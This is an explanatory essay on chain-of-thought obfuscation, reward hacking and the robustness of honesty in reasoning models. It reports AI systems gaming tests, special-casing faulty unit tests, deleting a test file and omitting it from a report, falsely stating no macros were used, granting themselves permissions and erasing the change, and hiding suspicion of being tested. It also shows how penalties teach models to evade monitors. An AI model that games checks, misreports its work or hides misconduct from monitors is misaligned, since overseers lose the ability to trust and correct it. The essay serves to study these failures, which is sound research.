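# Chain-of-thought obfuscation and the robustness of honesty in language models

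## What it means for honesty to be robust

Honesty in a language model is a tendency to state what the model believes to be true. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, count a statement as a lie if the model that generates it believes it is false, and a response as dishonest if it contains a lie. Their definition does not require intent to deceive. They infer a model's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly, from evidence such as a correct answer to the same question once the reason to answer falsely is gone.

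Honesty is robust to the extent that it persists under pressure. A model's account of its own misconduct is the hard case, because that is where training is most likely to penalize telling the truth. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalizing a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning could stop it from admitting them while it continued to cheat. This outcome is called chain-of-thought obfuscation. How much we can infer about honesty from it depends on where the model discloses what it did and how training rewarded or penalized that disclosure.

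### Reasoning models and the chain of thought

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Asking an ordinary model to "think step by step" makes it write out intermediate steps, which improves its answers to hard questions. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to do this without being asked. The text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought.

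The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's importance for reasoning models partly to tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training method in unusual detail. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A program then gave a reward for a correct final answer (a matching number in mathematics, or code that passed a set of test cases) and an equally weighted reward for using the tags properly. The algorithm scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing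 by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts receive a reward of 1 and the other 12 receive 0, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the successful texts and less likely to produce the others.

The program never judged the content of the reasoning, but the algorithm adjusted the model on the whole text, so reasoning that tended to come before right answers became more common. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The model also increasingly wrote "wait" and rechecked its steps, though nobody had shown it examples of this.

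In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper on AI safety by researchers from the large AI companies and several institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that if no reward depends on how a chain of thought looks, it can contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. They give two reasons to expect the chain of thought to be readable. First, some tasks require a model to reason in text, because the standard architecture passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, and a calculation with more serial steps than that has to go through the written words. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could manage without it.

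Only a model's tendency to show reasoning it could have done silently bears on its honesty. If it had to write out the steps to solve the problem, they are no more a sign of candor than the carried digits in a long multiplication. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the openness observed so far comes from necessity and how much from habit, so it is hard to read that openness as a sign of character.

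Training does not always leave the chain of thought unscored. DeepSeek's R1-Zero followed the recipe above, but for its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language and a safety reward that scored the entire response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing the intended task. Researchers also use the term when a model games a test or score after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a clean coding example. The model receives a programming problem and a set of unit tests, which run its code and compare the output with the expected output. One of the tests is wrong. For example, if the task were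 to add two numbers, the faulty test might list 6 as the expected sum of 2 and 3, and no correct program could pass it. The model has three tries, and after each it sees the expected and actual output for every test. It can also decline to submit anything. A submission counts as a hack if the code passes all the tests, including the faulty one, for instance by treating that one input as a special case.

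The study compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight settings, the trained model in every pair gamed its instructions more often than the earlier one, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was largest in coding. Part of it comes from greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat. The trained models also more often mentioned the task features that made cheating possible. The study could not determine whether they reasoned about those features more or only wrote down what the earlier models left unwritten.

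*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, handled a request for fast numerical code. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring system had already computed and returned it. METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On a related task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

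o3 was nevertheless open about its hacks. It described its strategies in its output, and where METR could inspect the chain of thought behind flagged runs, the reasoning closely matched the description. Its self-knowledge was inconsistent, though, since on some other tasks it reliably judged its hacks to be what the user wanted. Misconduct and concealment are separate behaviours, and a model can misbehave often while concealing little.

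### Three channels of disclosure

Disclosure is a model's statement, in any channel, of what it did or intends to do. A model can disclose in its answer to the user, in its chain of thought, or in reply to someone who asks afterwards, as o3 did when METR questioned it. If the disclosure is in the chain of thought, a monitor may find it. A monitor is a person or another model that reads the text to detect misconduct.

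OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) includes an exchange in which a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. Its answer didn't mention this and labelled each sentence "12" or "18", although the first sentence, labelled 12, has eleven words. When asked to report on its compliance, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement. Someone who read only the answer would have believed the counts were exact, and either the chain of thought or the report could have corrected that belief.

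A model's answer, chain of thought and report can differ in honesty because training treats them differently. Developers typically score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and style, and any of these can reward a confident falsehood. They often don't score the chain of thought. They may also leave the report unscored, or reward it only for honesty, as OpenAI did in the experiment with the chef's letter. OpenAI calls such a report a confession.

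OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. After models had finished a task, the researchers asked them follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". Reading only the replies helped monitors less than reading the reasoning that preceded them. The results are preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume that a model's report on request reveals its reasoning, or that a finding about one channel applies to the others without further evidence.

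### What would count as a stable disposition

A stable disposition is a tendency that persists in new situations and under training that discourages it, much like character in the everyday sense. A bookkeeper who reports her errors when nobody minds gives weaker evidence of honesty than one who keeps reporting them when each report reduces her pay. For language models, there are three tests of this stability, which differ in what the training does.

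The mildest test is whether disclosure occurs when nothing discourages it. Models in 2025 often passed. Korbak and colleagues collect cases in which a chain of thought announced the misconduct with phrases such as "Let's hack". Passing is weak evidence, though, because the model may have written the text only because it needed to work through the task, or out of a habit learned from human writing that it has not yet been given a reason to drop.

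A harder test is whether disclosure survives incidental pressure, meaning training that has another aim but also affects disclosure. Korbak and colleagues mention rewards for shorter reasoning and rewards for answers that look good to a rater. Rewarding the answer can also change the chain of thought, because largely the same network writes the reasoning and the answer. Such training can make a model less open even if no developer wants that. This test probably matters most in practice, since every commercial model undergoes some incidental pressure.

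The most severe test is a direct penalty, in which the grader reads the disclosure and lowers the reward because of it. The 2025 OpenAI finding is an example. Models should not be expected to pass this test completely, because enough training against almost any behaviour of a neural network will remove it. A more informative result is how much pressure it takes to remove the disclosure, and whether the misconduct stops before the admissions do or continues without them.

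Each test applies to each channel separately, and also to behaviours other than disclosure. For example, a model that shuts down when told to has so far passed only the mildest test.

### Why honesty might be worth singling out

Much of the interest in honesty comes from the hope that it is easier to train than good values in general. The post introducing the paper *Truthful AI* called truthfulness a "more concrete and approachable" target than avoiding AI risk. Whether a statement is true is at least a definite question, and people can often settle it without first agreeing on what a good outcome for humanity would be.

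Another argument is that honest systems should be simpler than deceptive ones. *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?*, a forum post from 2017 or earlier, estimated how often capable goal-directed systems would be honest by chance. Its admittedly invented figures were very low, with honesty making up about one part in 4,000 of the concepts humans use and far less of an AI's. A commenter objected to this way of counting. A deceptive system must work out the true answer and then work out what to say instead, while an honest system needs only the first step, so it should be simpler. The same commenter doubted that "honesty" was quite the right target, and wanted only a system that keeps predicting accurately. The argument is good as far as it goes, but it concerns which system is simpler to describe. Training selects for reward, so it favors the extra step when a true report would earn less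 reward.

The other hope is that an honest system would reveal its remaining faults. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an early version, in which a trainer teaches an AI to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about what is happening, such as why Alice has just wired a thousand dollars to the owner's account. The trainer can supply answers only when people know them, so the strategy depends on whether the AI also answers truthfully when they don't.

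Wang and colleagues describe the goal as a "truth serum", a technique that reliably makes any model honest. It would let developers interview a model about its own flaws before releasing it, even if the treated copy were useless for anything else. They tested techniques in five settings where models lie. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions if the user seems to intend harm. In another, a model follows a hidden instruction in code and denies that it exists. The researchers used no examples from these settings in their techniques, reasoning that honesty matters most where nobody can check it. Training on unrelated examples of honest behaviour raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty brought it to 65%. So honesty does generalize, but not yet reliably enough to depend on in an audit.

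*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports a more surprising transfer. Models trained to admit factual errors became more likely to confess hidden objectives under questioning, even when the prompt pressed them to conceal those objectives. This is evidence that honesty can carry over to new situations, which is half of what makes a disposition stable. It doesn't show what would happen if later training punished the confessions.

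### Honesty and shutdown in the 2015 definition of corrigibility

The idea that a safe system should be honest with its overseers is older than reasoning models. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the name to a property they wanted in any powerful AI system, that of cooperating with correction by the people who built it. They set four minimum conditions for a corrigible system:

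1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

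The first condition includes accepting shutdown on command, even with a task unfinished. The second is honesty toward the programmers. The paper groups them because it traces both failures to one cause. Suppose an agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal from the one it pursues. Judged by its current goal, a change would be a loss. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the change, and as good a reason to let the programmers believe that none is needed, a deception that can also keep it from being switched off.

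"Corrigibility" argues against adding penalties for deception, because the agent would keep its incentive to mislead and gain another to find ways of misleading that the penalty's definition didn't cover. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heat. The aim was instead to design a system in which the incentive never arose. This argument concerns idealized agents that maximize a fixed goal, and how closely a trained language model resembles one is an empirical question. But it is also the basis for the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural, meaning that goal-directed reasoning tends to work against it and so makes it hard to instil and keep. That difficulty appears to apply to honesty with one's overseers as much as to accepting shutdown.

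Later work separated shutdown from non-deception. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates the four conditions from 2015 but considers only requirements close to the first, leaving non-deception aside as a further requirement. He cites a 2024 proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley as a leading formulation. It requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to try neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. This rules out deception only when it serves to prevent or cause the press. An agent that lies about how it did its work but shuts down as soon as it is told to meets Thornley's conditions but not the 2015 ones.

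## How a penalty on admissions can select for silence

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* summarizes OpenAI's 2025 result as showing that training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought can stop the monitor from detecting bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. Soares and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with penalizing deception. Some arithmetic about rewards is enough to explain how this can happen.

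### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer trains a model on coding tasks so hard that honest work rarely passes the tests. An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.10, while an exploit, meaning an attempt that games the tests, earns 0.50. At first, the reward does not depend on whether the chain of thought admits the exploit. The developer then adds a monitor that subtracts 0.45 from the reward when the chain of thought admits it.

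| Attempt | Average reward before the fine | Average reward after the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exploit, admitted | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Exploit, not admitted | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty achieves part of what the developer wanted, since an admitted exploit now gets less reward than honest work. But an unmentioned exploit still gets the most reward, because the penalty doesn't apply to it. Even a penalty of 10 would leave that reward unchanged. A penalty of 0.30 would be worse, because an admitted exploit would then get a reward of 0.20, which is more than an honest attempt gets but still less than an unmentioned exploit.

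The training algorithm turns these differences into changes in behaviour. The method DeepSeek used compares each attempt's reward with the mean of its group. Suppose a group of 16 contains 12 admitted exploits and 4 honest attempts, and each receives the average reward for its type. The group's mean is 0.0625 and the honest attempts are above it, so training makes honest work more common, and the penalty seems to be working at this stage.

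Now suppose that 2 of the 12 exploits go unmentioned. The mean rises to about 0.12. The two silent exploits are 0.38 above it, while the honest attempts are now just below it. Training makes the silent exploits more common and everything else rarer, including honest work. As the silent exploits spread, the mean climbs towards 0.50 and the honest attempts fall further below it. A penalty that looks effective early in a run can therefore have the opposite result by the end if silent exploits ever turn up among the model's attempts.

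### When the penalty would work

A model may perform worse when it carries out the exploit without writing about it. Let *c* be the reward it loses as a result. The silent exploit then earns 0.50 − *c*. Honest work earns 0.10, so it is the better option only if *c* exceeds 0.40. If *c* is 0.20, the silent exploit still earns 0.30, three times the honest reward.

The figure of 0.40 is the gap between the reward for cheating and the reward for honesty. If honest attempts earned 0.45 on average, a deduction of 0.05 would be enough. The penalty is therefore least likely to work on tasks where the model's honest attempts mostly fail, which are also the tasks where cheating gains the most reward. A developer can also shrink the gap without touching the chain of thought, by repairing the faulty tests or choosing tasks the model can do.

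The other way the penalty can succeed is if the developer catches the cheating itself, for instance by inspecting the code. If inspection catches a fraction *p* of silent exploits and the developer applies the same penalty of 0.45 to each one caught, a silent exploit earns 0.50 − 0.45*p* on average. Honest work earns more once *p* exceeds about 0.89, or 0.40 if the penalty is 1. Unlike before, a larger penalty helps, because it applies to the misconduct.

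This calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but an experiment on lying suggests it isn't. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 exchanges, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one exchange, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. A lie earned a reward of 2 if a detector missed it and −1 if the detector caught it, while the truth earned 1. The detector used the internal activity of a small language model, and the researchers could set it to catch more or fewer lies.

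Under these rewards, a lie that the detector catches with probability *p* earns 2 − 3*p* on average, which is less than the 1 earned by honesty when *p* exceeds one third. But when the model learned from its own attempts, it switched from mostly lying to mostly honest answers only at a catch rate of roughly 70 to 80%. With a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, 93% of the model's answers after training were lies, and nearly all of them got past the detector. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% were lies.

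The discrepancy probably arises because training selects among lies as well as between lying and telling the truth. The lies that remain after training are those the detector tends to miss, so its success rate on the original lies is a poor guide to its success rate on the remaining ones. A developer who relies on catching cheating needs a detection rate that holds for whatever cheating remains after training, which is much harder to measure.

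The training method also affects how often models lie. When Cundy and Gleave trained models on the fixed pairs of replies, without letting them make their own attempts, the models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. A model trained this way has little chance to discover a lie that earns a high reward. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty for drifting from an honest starting point also brought the rate of lying towards zero. The models were small and had already had some training in honesty, and the researchers doubt that such a strong penalty is practical at the largest scale. Still, their results show that training against a detector does not always produce better-hidden misconduct.

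### Propensity and necessity

The model's loss from staying silent, *c*, gives a precise meaning to Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessity and propensity. *c* is large when the model needs to write a thought down and almost zero when it merely has a propensity to do so. In the second case, even a small penalty can be enough to make the model leave the thought out.

Models usually seem to admit reward hacking out of a propensity to verbalize their reasoning, rather than a need to. Writing code that special-cases one faulty test takes hardly any reasoning, and the words "Let's hack" contribute nothing to the code. The 2025 result also suggests this, because a model that keeps cheating successfully after it stops mentioning the cheating did not need to mention it. The earlier openness was real and useful to readers, but the task did not require it.

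A long piece of sabotage with many dependent steps is different, since the model might have to write out its plan. Even then, Korbak and colleagues caution that the model would have to write out only some of its reasoning. The incriminating part might be short enough to leave out. They add that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it internally. In terms of the example, *c* differs from one thought to the next and will probably shrink.

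The distinction also affects how much a developer loses when a penalty teaches a model to stay silent. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examines a case where OpenAI graded some reasoning by accident, considers a model that has learned not to mention goals its developers would object to. If the model tried to do something damaging, its chain of thought would probably still reveal the attempt, because the model would have to plan the action. But the developers would lose the early warning that the goals exist. Training pressure is thus more likely to suppress disclosure of motives than disclosure of plans, and motives are arguably more important for judging a model's honesty.

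### What the finding supports

The 2025 finding shows that training can stop a model from disclosing misconduct in its chain of thought without stopping the misconduct. A reasoning model's openness is therefore not a fixed feature of how it works. If training has penalized admissions, a chain of thought without them is weak evidence of good conduct.

A penalty on admissions may not always select for silence. The outcome depends on what the model loses by staying silent, the chance of catching the misconduct some other way, and what the model tries during training. A model that has stopped admitting an exploit in its reasoning also would not necessarily deny it in a separate report.

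The finding does not show that the model had a goal of deceiving anyone. In the group of 16, two attempts left out the admission by chance, and the algorithm made attempts like them more likely. No attempt had to contain a plan to conceal something or any representation of the monitor. But a model that did want to deceive its developers would end up behaving in much the same way, so the finding does not rule out such a goal either.

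### The dispute over shaping reasoning

Some writers conclude that developers should never train on a model's reasoning. The forum essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects their arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". He advises developers to train only on a model's final output and to reserve every method of inspecting how the model reached it for detecting misbehavior.

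Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In a passage the essay quotes, he observes that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and that current convention allows this for a model's behaviour but not for its chain of thought. He thinks developers should use evidence to decide which proxies are safe. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve readable reasoning, but they consider it plausible, "though far from clear", that training on reasoning could substantially improve a model's conduct. They accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement.

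Much of the shaping that dissenters defend is milder than a penalty on admissions, such as rewarding legible reasoning, or training a model on examples in which it reasons about its safety rules before answering, as OpenAI has done. Neither penalizes mentioning an exploit. The essay cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues that sorts rewards on the chain of thought by their relation to the reward on the output. Monitorability fell where the two conflicted, and the framework predicts no loss where they are independent. The worked example is a clear case of conflict, because the reward on the output favors the exploit and the penalty discourages any mention of it. Whether the two rewards conflict seems the most useful test for separating acceptable from unacceptable shaping, although a reward for tidy reasoning could come to fail it if graders began to see admissions as untidy.

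In a bolder form of the dissent, the trouble with the penalty is that it is too narrow, and pressure from several directions might remove the misconduct as well. The essay's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put backdoors into code without a monitor noticing. Reasoning helped the model succeed against a monitor of the code alone or a monitor of the reasoning alone, but it no longer helped when training used both monitors together. This is an encouraging sign that two monitors are hard to satisfy at once. But the researchers were deliberately training for misconduct, so the experiment measured how well a model could hide it, not whether an ordinary model under the same pressure would turn to honest work.

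Bronson Schoen's reply, which the essay also quotes, is that a developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought to see whether the improvement is genuine. A developer who trains on both needs a third check that training has not touched, and Schoen expects companies to go ahead without one unless somebody has shown that the method causes obfuscation. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model's internals and that training against one need not spoil the rest. He concedes that these methods have yet to prove important for much beyond detecting misuse. Schoen's argument is stronger for now, because the third check is still missing.

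A simple calculation shows how strong the benefit of wider pressure would have to be. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides the models a training process might produce into aligned models, schemers that a monitor can detect, and schemers that it can't. A schemer is a misaligned model that deceives its developers. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training only removes the detectable schemers, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also rises, to 14%. To keep the chance of an undetectable schemer at or below 10%, training must also shift the odds towards aligned models by a factor of at least 1.5. If the chances were instead 30%, 60% and 10%, the factor would have to be at least 3. The more misconduct a monitor finds across separate training runs, the more cautious the developer needs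 to be about training against the monitor.

One commenter on that post would keep monitors out of training almost entirely, because a company that has made its most obvious monitor useless can claim success and is hard to contradict. The author replies that training on the detected examples is sensible for failures that are frequent but individually do little harm. Reward hacking in ordinary coding work is arguably one of these failures, which may be why penalizing it is so tempting.

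Developers can also act on what they read without penalizing it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives Matt MacDermott's example, in which 90 of every 100 candidate models are misaligned, and a test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only to discard models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, and the chance that a surviving model is aligned rises from 10% to 50%. If the developer builds the same test into the reward, and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model learns to pass it and the chance stays at about 10%. The test keeps its value as evidence if the developer uses it only to discard models, but the developer has to be willing to throw away an expensive training run.

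## Whether a silent chain of thought is a dishonest one

A chain of thought that merely leaves out an exploit contains no lie, so it is not dishonest by Wang and colleagues' definition. We can conclude that a model has become less honest when its reasoning stops showing the cheating only if we also assume that the model owed its reader the admission or that it withheld the admission because of the reader. Whether either assumption is true depends partly on what kind of text a chain of thought is.

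### Working memory, concealment or a borrowed representation

One view is that a chain of thought is working memory rather than testimony, which a speaker offers to an audience as true. Nobody asked DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, to account for its conduct in its reasoning. An accountant's scratch paper can omit why she moved some money without being dishonest, because her duty to disclose applies to her tax return and her replies to an inspector. Likewise, a model's duty to disclose would apply to its answer and to any report it gives on request. This argument is weaker if the developer has told the model to keep a full record in its chain of thought. It also doesn't excuse a false justification, since scratch paper with invented sums looks like something prepared for a reader.

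Those who call the silence concealment can point out that the model still cheats on the same task and stopped writing the admission only after training penalized it. If a person stopped writing one particular sentence in her notes after being fined for it, we would say she was hiding something, even if the notes were private. Concealment may not require intent, so the silence could be concealment even if training removed the sentence without the model meaning to hide anything. A moth's wings conceal it from birds, although no moth planned the pattern. In this sense the silent model does conceal its cheating, and a developer has good reason to worry.

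In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) offer a third view. They treat the chain of thought as a representation, like the patterns of numbers inside a neural network, which training shapes to help produce outputs that earn a high reward. People can read it because it is in ordinary language, so they may mistake it for a complete account of the computation. But monitoring is a second use of the text, and ordinary training does not reward the model for preserving distinctions that only a monitor needs. Reusing a representation in this way works unevenly. They cite a study of 26 visual tasks in which what a network had learned for one task helped much more with some of the others than with the rest. On this view, a silent chain of thought is not dishonest, because it was never trained to be a complete account. Anwar and colleagues therefore train for monitoring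 as well, by rewarding chains that carry more information about the output.

This third account explains well why information is missing in general, but less well why a particular admission is missing after a penalty. Training that penalizes a topic shapes the representation partly to avoid that topic.

The three views lead to different expectations. If the chain of thought is working memory, it should omit harmless influences about as often as shameful ones. If the model is concealing something, the omissions should mostly be things a reader would object to. If openness is a by-product of training for the output, it should depend on how developers trained each model.

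### What models leave out without a penalty

Researchers usually measure how often a chain of thought omits an influence on the answer by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately states what influenced the answer.

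Anthropic researchers ran a well-known version of this test in April 2025. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young attributes this to training on outcomes. If that is right, models can be almost completely silent about an exploit even when they are not penalized for admitting it.

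Young then put the same six kinds of hint to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, which is consistent with Anwar and colleagues' view. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had earlier found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Training for reasoning may therefore have unintentionally increased this kind of disclosure.

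The differences between kinds of hint fit the concealment view poorly. Models were least open about hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited them to agree with someone (53.9%), although Young had expected them to be least open about answers they found in metadata or grading code. A model trying to look good would have more reason to hide that it copied from the grader than that it agreed with a professor. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the chain of thought serves as working memory, and if a harmful hint creates a problem the model has to work through while a helpful one can simply be used.

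These percentages are approximate: when Young applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates they produced differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The description "without a penalty" is also only roughly true of commercial models, because their developers seldom publish every reward they used and sometimes score the reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. Another explanation is that people don't expect the answer to a multiple-choice question to list everything that affected it. Still, if only the answer is testimony, any dishonesty in these experiments would be in the answers, particularly those that present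 a conclusion taken from a hint as if the model had derived it.

### How a hint can act without being named

A chain of thought can be a real part of how the model reached its answer even if it never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint studies treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in sentences must omit some of it. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that at least 80% of the chains from three small models left out a hint that had changed the answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored that answer.

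They then measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written steps. Let *p*(question, chain) be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer after reading a question and a chain of thought. The two effects they compared are:

- direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original chain) − *p*(plain question, original chain)
- indirect effect = *p*(plain question, chain written with hint) − *p*(plain question, original chain)

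Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 for the plain question and its original chain. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the chain raises it to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Using the plain question with the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint gives 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. The model can't see the hint in this last case, so the hint's influence must come through the written steps, even though they never mention it.

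For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it sometimes exceeded the direct effect. The direct effect generally dominated when the answer appeared in metadata, which suggests that the model was more often justifying an answer it had read there. So some silent chains do show the biased reasoning that led to the answer, but omit the hint that biased it. Others are closer to a cover story, and a reader can't distinguish the two kinds by checking whether the chain names the hint.

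Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains per question to see whether a model would mention the hint given more attempts. With the professor's hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts approached 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. With the other hints, the chance barely rose. They see the increase as a sign that the chains are incomplete, since a model that could not give a faithful account would not improve with more attempts. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains will mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the model can mention the hint, which matters for judging its honesty, but a monitor of a working system normally gets one chain, and that chain usually leaves the hint out.

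Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge also recognized only 31% of the chains that acknowledged the hint, so some of the chains it classed as silent did acknowledge it. But two of their other tests gave the same findings on chains that contained none of the hint's words. They claim only that the absence of a hint from the text does not prove unfaithfulness, and their evidence is enough to support that.

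### Unwritten suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview

In hint studies, researchers infer an unwritten influence from a change in the answer. Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, can look for the influence directly. Anthropic did this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. One of its tools is an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe the activations at a single token in words. Another identifies features, which are patterns of activation associated with a concept such as concealment. The verbalizer's descriptions can include made-up details, so Anthropic relies on them mainly when the same idea recurs across many tokens.

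Anthropic ran automated audits that put the model through staged situations, and checked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It excluded situations that mentioned testing. Of the model's turns in these conversations, 83.0% contained no sign of suspicion, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% contained a suspicion, which in most cases the model did not write down. Counted by conversation branch (each conversation as the model saw it), 28.7% contained unwritten suspicion. This is probably the source of the "about 29%" of transcripts in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a journalist's article about the system card. Anthropic found unwritten suspicion in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company.

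In one audit, a credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and made remarks that hinted at suicide. The model offered crisis resources, and throughout its reasoning it treated the customer as someone who might be in distress. The verbalizer's description of the model's activations included "This is an AI safety test scenario". Leaving this out of the reasoning was not obviously dishonest. A counsellor who half suspects a prank call may sensibly carry on as if the caller were real, and she might not mention the suspicion in her notes.

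However, the suspicion probably affected the model's behaviour. When Anthropic weakened an earlier version's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly. These chains of thought therefore seem to have left out an influence on the model's behaviour, much as those in the hint studies do. This matters to anyone who treats an audit as evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

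Some unwritten thoughts concerned graders. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file, reasoning in writing that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer described a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model therefore disclosed the deletion in its written reasoning, but left the worry out of both the reasoning and the final report. In another task, the model used macros after being told not to, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. That statement was false and would count as dishonest whatever the chain of thought contained.

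Anthropic also examined two cover-ups. In the first, the model gave itself a permission it was not supposed to have and arranged for the change to erase itself afterwards, adding a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer's output for this step was "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. In the second, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, then submitted it with a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its chain of thought openly stated this plan, including that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight", although the submitted answer was deceptive.

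Transformer concludes from the first case that the model knew it was breaking the rules and then lied about it. The evidence for that reading is fairly good, because the text gave an innocent reason while the activations pointed to another. But Anthropic found such cover-ups only rarely, and only in earlier versions of the model. It also compared the model with a version from before the later stages of training, starting both from the same points in transcripts just before misconduct. Deception and concealment had become slightly less common, even though cheating on tasks had become more common. Unwritten awareness did persist in a successor model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's system card for it describes awareness of being tested or graded as significant and "not always verbalized".

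### Telling concealment from omission

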